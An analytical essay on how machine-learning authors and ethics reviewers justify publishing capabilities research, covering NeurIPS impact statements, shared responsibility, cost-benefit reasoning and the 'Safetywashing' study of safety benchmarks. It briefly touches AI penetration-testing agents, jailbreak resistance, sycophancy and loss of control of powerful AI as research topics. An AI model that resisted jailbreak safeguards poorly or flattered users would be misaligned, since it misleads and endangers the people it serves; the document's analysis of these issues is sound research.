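NeurIPS excused "very theoretical" work and general work in the same sentence, but a theorem about an existing algorithm may give nobody a new ability, while a general method gives one to everybody who adopts it, whatever their purpose. Much capabilities research is general without being theoretical. A faster way to train neural networks, for example, has thousands of applications rather than one in particular. That makes it hard to say which harm will follow, but it is a poor reason to expect no harm at all.

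The premise that research harms people only through applications is mostly right. Exceptions include the electricity researchers use to train a model and the personal data they collect for it. Hecht and colleagues pointed out a bigger problem, which is that the argument is inconsistent when an author also promises benefits from a general method, since those benefits depend on unknown applications too. People can also apply a theorem without building anything, for instance by citing it as evidence that a system is reliable.

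History gives some support to the premise that nobody can foresee how people will use general work. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or seemed likely to for many years. Number theory later became the basis of public-key encryption, which both armies and civilians use. Hardy had little way to predict this, since digital computers barely existed in 1940.

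Machine learning has closer examples. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce data, such as images, while another learns to distinguish it from real data. They tried the method on handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures. Within about five years, researchers had used later versions to produce convincing photographs of people who did not exist. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, and tested it mainly on translation.

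Some of these authors could foresee the consequences of their work more easily than others. Forgery is an obvious use for a method meant to produce images that a trained classifier cannot distinguish from real ones, even when the first results are blurry. It was much harder to foresee that work on better translation would lead to general-purpose chatbots. Vaswani and colleagues did write that they planned to extend the transformer to images, audio and video, so they expected it to be widely useful, whatever they thought about the consequences.

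People remember these methods because they turned out to matter, and most general methods from the same years changed very little. The examples show that a statement of no foreseeable harm is weak evidence that no harm will follow, but not that researchers who develop general methods can usually predict harm any better.

NeurIPS instead asks whether there is a direct path from the paper to a harmful application. *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles* (Vu and Watson, 2026) reproduces the current NeurIPS checklist guidance in full. Under this guidance, authors who make generative models more realistic have good reason to mention that people could spread disinformation with the resulting deepfakes. Authors who present a general-purpose optimisation method, however, do not have to mention that it "could enable people to train models that generate Deepfakes faster".

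NeurIPS allows authors here to omit that a better optimiser helps people who make deepfakes, but does not deny it. That is reasonable, because the same remark would fit every paper on optimisation, so readers would learn nothing specific from it. However, permission to omit a generic remark does not justify writing that the work has no consequences. ICML's exception for speculative risks has a similar limit, since authors who need not address them "comprehensively" can still write a sentence or two.

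A paper on a general method can also be specific about the size of the improvement. Halving the cost of training matters more for misuse than cutting it by 1%, and authors usually give this figure in their results. They could add which harmful uses are currently too expensive and whether the saving is large enough to make them affordable. This would take some research, but they wouldn't have to guess at a particular application.

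An ethics reviewer at NeurIPS 2021 took a similar position on a paper the reviewer called "upstream", meaning far removed from any use. The reviewer accepted that harms are easier to think of in applied work, but still thought the authors should have discussed possible applications and what they would mean for society.

### Three checklist answers from 2026

The NeurIPS checklist now requires authors to address the effects of their work. Three partly or wholly theoretical papers from 2026 contain answers of very different quality. These examples don't show how common each kind of answer is.

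Vu and Watson study tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They prove how fast one kind of ensemble learns and present a way to compress trained ensembles into much smaller models. They answered yes to the question on impacts. They explained that their contribution is foundational and so has "no direct social impacts", and mentioned one possible benefit, lower use of resources. They named no harm, so their explanation does not support the "yes".

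Their answer is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In the introduction, they write that compression would let people run these models on devices that cannot hold the full versions. Since they foresaw that use, they could also have asked who might be worse off because of it, for example if a compressed model lost more accuracy for some groups of people than for others. In a separate answer about safeguards, they write that their materials have a general-purpose use and "therefore" no high risk of misuse. The risk probably is low, but because tree ensembles are old and freely available, not because they are general-purpose.

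Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a more careful answer in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, which proposes a way to estimate, from the training process alone, how well a neural network will perform on unseen data. They answered "not applicable" and explained that they offer no deployable system, generative model or user-facing application. They added that they knew of no direct path to a specific impact, good or bad, "beyond the generic effects of progress in learning theory".

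Yang and colleagues make the no-foreseeable-harm argument in its most defensible form. They acknowledge that progress in theory has effects, and they do not claim benefits while denying harms. Their answer would be even better if they had described those effects. A reliable way to predict performance from the training process could save developers some trial and error, which would help people build more capable models for any purpose.

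*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* gives the most informative answer of the three. It warns that someone might cite its bounds in place of a proper test, a danger that comes from the theory itself. The bounds hold only under stated assumptions, and the authors evaluated them on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. A reader who skipped the assumptions could trust a system too much, even if nobody built anything from the paper.

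One paper calls any path from its work to the misuse of more capable models indirect, because it studies a controlled formal task and releases only research code. Its appendix makes this less convincing, because the authors studied more than the formal task. They report that eight publicly available language models became much more accurate on deeply nested tasks when the authors split each task into separate calls to the model. At the deepest level tested, accuracy rose from between 1% and 15% to between 43% and 99%. Developers could use this finding straight away, though the path to misuse may still be long.

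### The argument that the risk already exists

Authors who make the inherited-risk argument first admit that their work carries risks. Liu and colleagues quote a paper on clustering, the automatic sorting of data into groups, which acknowledges that clustering methods in general, including its own, can raise problems of fairness and privacy. The paper then says that the research "is not expected to introduce new negative societal impact" beyond what was already known. The reasoning is that clustering has known risks and the new method has only those risks, so it adds none.

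Liu and colleagues call this argument common but do not report how many authors used it. They found that authors used it to defend their papers as only continuing existing problems, and to explain why they would not try to reduce the harm. Some authors wrote that they could not separate the problems in their own paper from those of the research community, which implies that no single paper can fix them.

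The admission is often accurate, and it is more informative than a flat denial. The mistake is to infer "no more harm" from "no new kind of harm". People already write fake product reviews, so a cheaper way to generate them creates no new kind of harm, but it could produce far more fake reviews. This is a particular problem for capabilities research because researchers seek publication by improving on earlier methods. If they show that their method outperforms its predecessors, they need to explain why it would not also work better for people who misuse it.

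Authors can sometimes explain why a paper does no harm or no new harm. A group spreading disinformation may already have more text than it can use and lack only an audience, in which case a better text generator would help it very little. A new method may also perform about as well as older ones and be interesting for other reasons. But the authors have to supply these facts about the particular paper and the particular harm. Pointing out that the paper belongs to a subfield isn't enough.

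### Many small contributions

Even an author who correctly reports a tiny effect may be part of a large one. Suppose that a harmful use of AI costs $1 million, and that each of 200 papers cuts the cost by 1%. If the savings compound, the cost after all 200 papers is

$1,000,000 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ $134,000

which is a fall of about 87%. The cost halves after 69 papers. The first paper saves $10,000 and the last about $1,350, so all 200 groups of authors could truthfully write that their paper barely changed the cost. The number of papers is not far-fetched either, since NeurIPS alone accepted 1,898 in 2020.

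The calculation depends heavily on the savings compounding. Many improvements are alternatives, such as rival training methods, and a developer who adopts one cannot also adopt the others. If developers could combine only 20 of the 200 improvements, the cost would fall by 18%. It would fall by the same amount if all 200 compounded but each saved only 0.1%. One paper may also be responsible for most of the fall. In that case the claim to have added nothing would be nearly right for the other 199 papers but badly wrong for that one, and the authors might not know in advance which paper it would be.

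In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, but together they cause severe pain. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. On this view, an author cannot dismiss a safety objection just by showing that one paper's contribution is tiny.

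The comparison with research is imperfect because the torturers' buttons only cause pain, whereas a cheaper training method lowers the cost of useful work as well as harmful work. Parfit's reasoning therefore doesn't determine whether anyone should publish. He also supposed that the torturers know what they are doing together and believe that enough others will take part, and authors can reply that their situation is different.

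The best reply is that one author can neither foresee nor control the total effect of all the papers. She does not know how many others will appear, whether their savings will compound or which harmful uses will become affordable. If she withholds her paper and the other 199 still appear, the cost falls to about $135,000 instead of $134,000, and whatever good her paper would have done is lost. Liu and colleagues connect authors' behaviour with the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any one of them accountable.

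Individual authors' lack of control over the trend is a strong reason not to expect them to hold back. Any effective limit would probably have to come from those who influence many papers at once, such as conferences, funders and laboratories. Lack of control is a weaker reason for saying nothing, because an author can describe a trend that she can't stop. The argument that authors can't foresee the combined effect of many papers is also weaker than it first appears. Researchers survey recent work in their subfield to show that their own paper is new, so they usually know that many others are pushing in the same direction, and roughly how fast. They are often best placed to describe the combined effect.

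### How ethics reviewers used the same argument

Reviewers, like authors, sometimes point to the wider field. Of the 96 ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021 that Liu and colleagues read, 14 (14.6%) placed a paper's ethical problem in its subfield or in the field as a whole. Liu and colleagues do not say how many of the 14 reviewers meant this as an excuse, but they quote some who did and some who did not.

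Some reviewers used the claim that a paper does no new harm to argue against rejection. One considered a paper on conditional generative adversarial networks, a version of Goodfellow's method that lets the user specify what to generate. The reviewer saw some ethical concern in improving a technology that people could misuse, but thought the concern was not specific to these networks and did not prevent acceptance. Another reviewer discussed two large image datasets that raised ethical questions. Because the datasets were reasonably well established, the reviewer thought no single group of authors should have to settle whether researchers ought to use them. This is fair to those authors, but if every reviewer reasoned this way about every paper, nobody would ever have to answer the question.

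Other reviewers started from the same observation but asked for more. In one case, the authors had admitted that their approach needed a lot of data but, by the reviewer's account, replied that every other approach did too. The reviewer called this an important first step that did not address the core issues. Another reviewer assessed a paper on federated and split learning, techniques for training a shared model without gathering everyone's raw data in one place. This reviewer attributed the ethical problems to the techniques and not to the paper, but still asked the authors to explain how known privacy criticisms applied to their work, particularly because they used sensitive health data.

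A third reviewer thought that the ethical problems with a paper on image generation came entirely from the general topic and not from the specific algorithm. But because the paper had advanced the state of the art, the reviewer concluded that "this work inherits the ethical issues of the broader problem". The reviewer thus treated inheritance as a reason why the risk was the authors' too, although authors usually mention it to explain why a risk is not theirs to deal with.

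The reviewers disagreed partly about what they were deciding. A risk that a whole subfield shares is a poor reason to reject one paper, since the conference would have to reject the others too, but it can still be a good reason to ask the authors to discuss the risk. The reviewer of the data-hungry method drew this distinction, telling the authors that they did not have to "fix" the problems but should be able to explain how the problems affected their view of the model's value.

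## The claim that harm depends on someone else

Authors who attribute a risk to their whole subfield blame nobody in particular. Others point to someone whose later decision would cause the harm, such as a criminal who misuses the method or a company that applies it carelessly. Written out in full, their reasoning goes like this:

1. A published method harms nobody by itself.
2. It leads to harm only if another person uses it badly.
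3. That person could choose not to, and the authors have no control over the choice.
4. Responsibility for the harm therefore lies with that person and not with the authors.

The first three steps are often true. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because two people can be responsible for the same harm. A speeding driver is to blame for a crash, but so is a mechanic who knew the brakes were faulty and said nothing.

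### Whom authors point to

Liu and colleagues coded 231 NeurIPS statements from 2021, of which 33 (14%) mentioned malicious users. Authors often wrote that the same property that made their work useful could also enable misuse. One group working on verifying neural network behavior wrote that exposing a network's flaws can help developers fix them but also help an adversary exploit them.

Liu and colleagues thought these authors seemed to regard some harms as inevitable once a user had bad intentions. That may be unfair to some of them. Conferences ask authors to consider misuse, so an author who mentions malicious users may only be doing what the conference asked. The 14% is therefore an upper limit on the share of authors in the sample who blamed malicious users.

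Slightly more authors, 41 (18%), wrote about improper application, such as using a method in conditions it does not suit. One group warned that its method for cleaning up noisy images might fail if the noise did not follow the assumed pattern. Another wrote that people could use its video method "for a variety of purposes beyond our control". Authors often left such problems to practitioners, the people who apply a method in a particular field. They asked them to take "caution" or "care", but rarely explained what that involved.

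Some authors attributed possible harm to the data that others would supply. In a paper on imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert, the authors wrote that harm could follow if the expert's behaviour was flawed. Liu and colleagues report that 14% of statements blamed bad input, but they also give the number as 23, which is 10% of the 231 statements, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

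Other authors left the problem to future research. One group wrote that further study of how to measure a system's uncertainty would be "essential" to minimise harm if anyone used the group's method in the real world. Liu and colleagues do not report how many authors deferred to future research or to practitioners.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that 72 of 300 hand-coded statements from 2020 (24%) indicated who should act to reduce harm. One group quoted in the paper looked to regulators and welcomed efforts to create a legal framework protecting users' privacy. In some of the 72 statements, the authors said that they would act themselves, for example by joining policy discussions.

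Another 22 statements (7.3%) recommended action without saying who should take it. For example, a 2021 paper described an algorithm that someone could use to identify minorities and discriminate against them. The paper said, "It should be ensured that the proposed method cannot be used" for harmful purposes. Liu and colleagues discuss this as a proposed mitigation, but nobody could carry it out because the paper didn't specify who should act or what they should do.

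### From recognising a danger to reducing it

Few authors in the 2021 sample did more than describe a danger. The NeurIPS guidelines called for a discussion of mitigations, but only 26 authors (11%) proposed one and five (2.2%) carried one out. Ethics reviewers also asked for discussion more often than action. In 49 of 96 reviews (51%), they recommended identifying or discussing an ethical issue, and in 26 (27%) they recommended reducing harm. One reviewer, however, thought that authors who demonstrated a privacy attack should ideally have had a defence ready at the same time.

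All these figures cover machine learning in general. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviews security research that is closer to capabilities research. It examines the ethics text in 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each of which presents an AI agent for penetration testing, or attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses. Developers of these agents are trying to make AI do more without human help, and a criminal could use the same agent against someone who never agreed to a test.

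In 31 of the papers (57%), the authors recognised this dual use, meaning that the same result can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In eight (15%), they reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. The share rises to a third if generic security advice is counted. The authors documented weighing harms against benefits and explicitly deciding to go ahead in only four papers (7%).

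The authors were much more thorough about protecting their own experiments. They described precautions in 49 papers (91%), such as isolating the agent from other systems or having a person confirm its actions. Those precautions do little for the public if someone else later runs the agent without them. Half of the papers came with published code or prompts. Authors who released them were more likely to recognise dual use than those who did not (70% against 44%), so recognising the danger did not generally lead authors to withhold their code or prompts.

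Happe and Cito coded what authors reported doing, which may differ from what they did. In 23 papers, the authors did not say whether their system was available, and some may have withheld it for safety reasons without explaining. When Happe and Cito counted every such silence and all generic advice as a countermeasure, they got a generous upper bound of 38 papers (70%). The true share of papers whose authors took some step could be anywhere between 15% and 70%.

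Recognising a danger may still lead authors to suggest defences. Among authors who recognised dual use, 52% offered at least generic defensive advice, compared with 9% of the others. Concrete countermeasures came from 23% and 4% respectively, but with so few papers that difference could be due to chance.

Research on the security of language models shows a similar gap. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks and defences. Of these, 41 did not discuss ethics at all, and 37% mentioned misuse. None reported coordinated disclosure, in which researchers privately tell a product's maker about a flaw and allow time for a fix before publishing.

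Some of these omissions have reasonable explanations. Many of the researchers tested old models, or models they had trained themselves, so they may have had nobody obvious to tell. A company also can't repair a language model by changing a line of code, and retraining it may cost too much. But even researchers who tested recent commercial models did not say whether they had contacted the company.

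The gap also appears in what researchers say about their own habits. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of people who work on language technology. It uses "dual use" more narrowly, to mean the malicious reuse of work that its creators intended to be harmless. Of the 48 people who completed the survey, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The most common answer to how they prevented misuse was that they took no steps (31.8%), followed by choosing tasks they believed were hard to misuse (22.7%). People interested in the subject were probably more likely to finish the survey, so inaction may be more common in the field as a whole.

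### When another person's choice removes responsibility

Lawyers have long considered when one person's choice relieves another of responsibility. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described the principle that if a second person freely and deliberately exploits a situation, knowing what they are doing, the law usually treats the resulting harm as that person's doing alone. On this principle, if a fraudster uses a general text generator, the fraudster is responsible for the fraud rather than the researchers who developed the generator.

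The principle has exceptions. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a house empty and unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in. The court held the decorator liable for the loss. The thief had acted freely and deliberately, but the decorator had a duty to lock the door, and that duty existed to keep thieves out.

Authors can reply that the decorator had a contract with the householder, but researchers have none with the victims of a later crime. This reply is good for most research but weaker where a profession has accepted a duty to guard against misuse. NeurIPS, for example, tells authors in its code of ethics to add safeguards to models with a high risk of misuse.

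*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a more flexible test for companies that build and use AI. It would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The regulated user would remain primarily responsible, but the system's developers would be accountable for the risks they shaped.

The test gives different results for cases that the authors' argument does not distinguish. A researcher who publishes a slightly better optimisation algorithm contributes little to any particular crime, knows nothing about it and could hardly have prevented it. A researcher who releases a ready-to-run system after describing its most obvious misuse contributes more, knows more and could have restricted access. The criminal is mainly to blame in both cases, but only the second researcher bears a substantial share.

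Nanayakkara and colleagues cite the philosopher Heather Douglas, who distinguishes recklessness, which is going ahead despite an unreasonable risk, from negligence, which is failing to foresee and mitigate one. A candid impact statement could therefore count against its author, because it proves that the author knew about the danger. An author who describes a serious danger and does nothing about it can be accused of recklessness. An author who doesn't mention the danger may still be negligent if they should have foreseen it.

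Blaming careless practitioners is less convincing than blaming criminals. Hart and Honoré's principle covers people who know what they are doing, and a doctor who doesn't know that a model fails on certain patients hasn't made an informed choice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that users may be unaware of a risk because suppliers keep information confidential or don't realise they have created the risk, or because it appears only when several components work together. Researchers who publish a method have usually tested it and often know more about its weaknesses than later users do.

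A specific warning therefore transfers more responsibility than a vague one. If authors report that their classifier misses a third of tumours in scans from older machines, a hospital that uses it on those scans has made its own mistake. The hospital learns almost nothing from a warning that only asks doctors to use the classifier with care.

The same reasoning applies to bad data. A practitioner who chooses a biased dataset is responsible for that choice, but the authors can measure how much biased data degrades their method and report the result. If they release a trained model, they chose the training data themselves.

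Regulators and future researchers are different because they would fail to prevent the harm rather than cause it. A missing law does not excuse someone who took an unreasonable risk. Regulators also depend partly on researchers to tell them what a new method can do. Leaving a problem to future research can be honest when the authors lack the expertise to solve it. But people can use the method as soon as it is public, even if no one ever develops the promised remedy.

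### The problem of many hands

Someone trying to assign responsibility fairly may still be unable to find out whose decision caused a harm. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of "many hands" in computing and found it at four levels. Within a company, no single person makes all the decisions about a piece of software. Separate groups of engineers build its parts, often adding code from outsiders. The finished software depends on other software, and both run on hardware that can also fail.

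*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extended the analysis to machine learning. Different people may define the task, collect the data, design the model, train it and monitor it in use. Many developers also start from a model that another organisation has trained, and that model is itself the work of many people.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients to see first, and the system overlooks some who are seriously ill. The cause may be unrepresentative data, a weakness in the original model, a later developer's adjustments or the hospital's decision to use the system without enough supervision. Everyone involved can truthfully say that others' decisions mattered too. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each party can plausibly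 blame another.

In the hospital, one person's mistake may have caused nearly all the harm, and nobody can tell whose it was. This differs from the earlier problem of many small contributions, where every author knows roughly what their paper added, but the addition is tiny.

Someone can be responsible for a harm even when nobody knows who. Cooper and colleagues treat blame as a combination of causation and fault, and the involvement of many people mainly obscures causation. Researchers who hid a known weakness in a model were at fault whether or not anyone can trace a patient's injury to it. Cooper and colleagues add that the creators of a general-purpose model could bear at least part of the blame for later harm if they do not make its intended use clear. Cooper and colleagues also consider tracing the source of such harms a technical challenge that researchers can address.

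Cooper and colleagues also draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to people who can question and judge it. Authors can owe such an explanation even when they are not mainly to blame for the harm. Conferences impose a similar but weaker obligation when they require authors to discuss harms but not to prevent every misuse.

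### What authors know and control

Authors can still reply that they lack the knowledge or power to influence what happens after publication. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports interviews with 27 AI engineers, who often saw ethical questions as beyond their power, ability or responsibility. One reason is that developers build AI systems from reusable parts. They need to know how to use each part but not how it works inside, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. This makes large systems manageable, but the person who builds a component may never learn where others use it.

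Some researchers also lack the power to prevent misuse. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) points out that engineers may have little influence within their organisations. A doctoral student may have no say over whether a laboratory releases a model. In Kaffee and colleagues' survey, only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support in preventing misuse. Once people have copied a model or its code, even the head of the laboratory can't recall it.

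These are good reasons not to hold authors responsible for every later use, but weaker reasons for doing nothing before publication. Liu and colleagues argue that authors who describe their work as neutral separate design from deployment too sharply. They also suspect, but did not test, that authors who write about their lack of control may come to believe in it more strongly.

Before publication, the authors or their employer decide whether to release code, a trained model, data or only a description. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) recommends that policymakers consider how developers release AI systems when deciding who should address the harms. Authors can use a licence to forbid particular uses. One group told a NeurIPS ethics reviewer that it "actively" did not want anyone to use its model in production. A licence would give that wish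 some legal force, though it would not stop everyone.

Withholding everything isn't always safer. Security researchers have largely rejected secrecy as a defence, because secrets are hard to keep and create a false sense of safety. Lent and colleagues found no usable code for 36% of the papers they surveyed, and counted this as a shortcoming. They argue that criminals will find time to rebuild an attack from its description, while defenders are usually too busy. Authors therefore have to judge whether their code would help attackers or defenders more. They can explain the decision in a few sentences, as Lent and colleagues recommend.

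Authors also choose the data for their experiments. One group in the security survey studied how private information leaks by adding invented personal records to its data, which avoided exposing real people. Authors largely control their documentation too, which can include the intended uses, the conditions under which a method fails and the tests they did not run. Kaffee and colleagues propose a checklist whose first question is whether authors have explicitly outlined the intended use of what they created.

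That checklist also includes questions about whether anyone could use the work for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. Lent and colleagues object that in security research the answer will typically be yes, so these questions do little to help authors prevent misuse. The same is probably true of general-purpose language models. Three more questions cover prevention, but they are mostly about whether the authors' institution offered resources, training or an ethics review. An author whose institution offers nothing could answer no to all three and still have taken sensible precautions.

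Finally, authors can often choose when to publish. Lent and colleagues advise researchers who find a security flaw to contact the affected company 60 to 90 days before publishing. They cite Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who reported a vulnerability to OpenAI in 2024 and released their paper only after the company had responded and reduced the risk. This approach suits a flaw that someone can fix. Most capabilities papers present an improvement, so their authors may have no particular company to warn, and their decisions about release and documentation matter more.

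## The claim that benefits outweigh risks or that capability brings safety

An author can accept that a paper carries risks, and that she shares responsibility for them, and still defend publishing it. She may argue that the benefits are larger than the risks, or that a more capable system is also safer. Authors often don't separate these arguments, because a sentence such as "our method is more accurate" can support either one. But an author has to compare benefits with risks to make the first argument, and show that accuracy lowers the risk itself to make the second.

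### How much authors write about benefits

In 2020, NeurIPS asked authors to discuss both the good and bad effects of their work, and their statements leaned modestly towards the good. In a rough word count, Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 synonyms of "negative" per statement. 90% of statements had at least one positive word, and 80% had at least one negative word. Synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation".

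Researchers who apply for grants also write broader-impact statements, usually to promote a project's benefits. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that some may have assumed NeurIPS wanted the same thing.

That kind of confusion explains less in 2021, when NeurIPS asked only about negative impacts. Liu and colleagues found that 84 of the 231 statements they examined (36%) still discussed positive impacts, and some discussed nothing else. Yet only two authors or groups wrote outright that the benefits outweigh the harms. One urged caution about malicious uses but believed that "ultimately, these AI advances will do more good than harm". Given the sample size, probably fewer than about 3% of 2021 statements made such a claim.

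Authors much more often set benefits next to harms and leave the reader to draw the conclusion. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe statements from 2020 that list benefits at length and close with a brief caveat, though they don't report how many took this form. One group ended by noting that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities", and that theirs was no exception. The same is true of thousands of other papers, and the reader doesn't learn whether an army would find this method more useful than the ones it already has.

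Another 17 of the 300 hand-coded statements (5.7%) described the work as democratising, meaning that it would make a technology available to more people or organisations. One group wanted researchers to pool volunteers' computers to train models on a scale that only large corporations could otherwise afford. Most of these authors treated wider access as a benefit, but one group that had made image generation easier to control also described a risk. They wrote that their method could help more kinds of people create content, but would also lower the technical barrier to making harmful deepfakes. Here the benefit and the risk have the same cause, so a statement that mentions only the benefit is incomplete.

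### What a real weighing needs

To support the claim that benefits outweigh harms, authors would have to put both in comparable terms and estimate how likely each is. They would also have to say who gains and who loses, and what would happen if they did not publish.

Suppose that researchers develop a cheaper way to imitate a person's voice. A million people with honest uses for it, such as dubbing videos, would save $20 each, or $20 million in total. There is also a 10% chance that fraudsters will adopt the method, in which case 5,000 victims will lose $10,000 each. The expected loss is

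0.10 × 5,000 × $10,000 = $5 million

so the paper seems to do $15 million more good than harm.

Without the paper, honest users could still get nine-tenths of the saving from a commercial service, so the paper is worth only $2 million to them. Fraudsters could not use the service, because the company checks its customers, so the paper is responsible for the whole expected loss. Compared with that alternative, the paper does $3 million more harm than good, even though the method is the same.

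In this second case, the benefits are larger only if the chance of fraud is below 4%. Few authors could estimate it that precisely, so it would be more honest to report the threshold than to claim that the benefits outweigh the risks. Even a favourable total does not show that the authors chose the best way to publish, because they have more than two options. If they published the method but released the trained model only to people they had vetted, the chance of fraud might fall to 2% and the benefit to $1.8 million, for a net gain of $800,000.

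Totals also don't show who bears the losses. Someone who saves $20 barely notices, but a victim who loses $10,000 may be ruined, and never agreed to accept that loss so that others could save.

Authors who can't put a number on a harm can still analyse it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow a formula from industrial safety:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

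The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. In the voice example, the hazard is a convincing fake, exposure is the number of people who receive fraudulent calls, and vulnerability depends on how readily banks accept a voice as proof of identity. The paper could at least explain which of these factors it changes.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide the result by people's ability to cope. If nobody could recover from losing control of a powerful AI system, the divisor is zero and the risk has no limit. This works better as a reason to discuss irreversible harms separately than as a literal calculation, which would make every benefit irrelevant and rule out any paper with any chance of contributing to such a disaster, including papers on safety.

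Most papers don't warrant this much analysis, and an author who simply writes that she expects more good than harm is stating an honest belief. But the author whom Liu and colleagues quote made that claim about "these AI advances" in general. It could be true of the advances as a whole and still be false of a particular one, just as medicine does more good than harm overall even though some drugs don't.

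### When authors present capability as the benefit

Many authors count the capability itself as the benefit. In the hand-coded sample from 2020, 30% of statements mentioned efficiency, 15.3% mentioned how widely a method applies and 12.7% mentioned accuracy, mostly as good things. Authors did not always explain what people would gain from these qualities. These figures are for mentions of a capability across machine learning in general, and nobody appears to have counted how often authors claim that a capability makes AI safer.

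Efficiency is a capability that can help or harm. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote one group that wrote that running neural networks on people's own devices could protect their privacy, since less data would go to the cloud, and another that warned that cheaper devices of this kind could make heavy surveillance worse.

In 2021, one group acknowledged that training transformers harms the environment and offered their own algorithm, which needs far less computation, as a mitigation. Liu and colleagues count this among the five statements whose authors had carried out a mitigation. The algorithm saves energy each time someone trains a model, but total energy use also depends on how many more models people train as a result. The economist William Stanley Jevons made this point about coal in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption by making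 steam power worthwhile for more purposes.

### Capabilities externalities and the x-risk sheet

Research intended to improve safety often makes systems more capable too, a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capabilities externality. They imagine a researcher who wants to improve a model's score on a safety measure. She could raise the score without changing the model's general abilities, or raise both together. They argue that the effect of raising both is harder to judge, because a more intelligent model may avoid mistakes but may also do more damage if someone misdirects it. They do not regard greater capability as bad in itself.

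One recommendation is that researchers measure both safety and capability, and show that safety improved by more than capability alone would explain. For example, software that detects unusual images tends to work better when the underlying image classifier is more accurate. A new detection method adds safety beyond this default improvement only if it works better than the classifier's accuracy would predict.

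To help authors make this case, Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the x-risk sheet, a 15-question form for safety papers. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Six of the questions concern the balance between safety and capability. Authors explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and describe a way it could hasten capabilities or existential risks. They then tick one box if the work advances goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency, and another if its safety benefit comes with or results from greater capability. Most capabilities researchers who claim to improve safety would have to tick the second box, which can count as evidence against the claim that the work improves the balance.

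Hendrycks and Mazeika completed sheets for several published papers, including two of their own. In the sheet for one paper, on teaching AI agents to behave morally in text-based games, they disclosed that they had modified a popular software library to make a language model generate text more efficiently, and that this contributed to capabilities research. Few impact statements are as specific, but Hendrycks and Mazeika left the box for efficiency unticked because other tools already offered similar speedups. They may be right that the effect was small, but their reason is close to the argument that a paper adds no new harm.

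In the other sheet, on a method for detecting anomalies, the designers of this form for analysing risk conceded that totalitarian governments could use such detectors to entrench themselves. They then asserted that "the myriad benefits outweigh this risk" without comparing the two.

It is hard to tell how many other authors have used the sheet, as nobody appears to have counted. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL Rolling Review do not ask for it. The organisers of a 2022 NeurIPS workshop on machine-learning safety offered $50,000 in awards to papers that explained well how they related to existential risk, which gave authors a reason to do such an analysis, though not necessarily on this sheet.

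### Do safety tests measure safety?

An author who claims that a more capable system is safer may support the claim with a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, put each test on a common scale and arranged the results in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then found the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The score of model *i* is

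capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. The researchers ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, with a higher result always meaning a safer model. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation with capability behaves much like another capability test.

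The table gives some of the results for chat models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, and sycophancy is the tendency to give users the answer they seem to prefer.

| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
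| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

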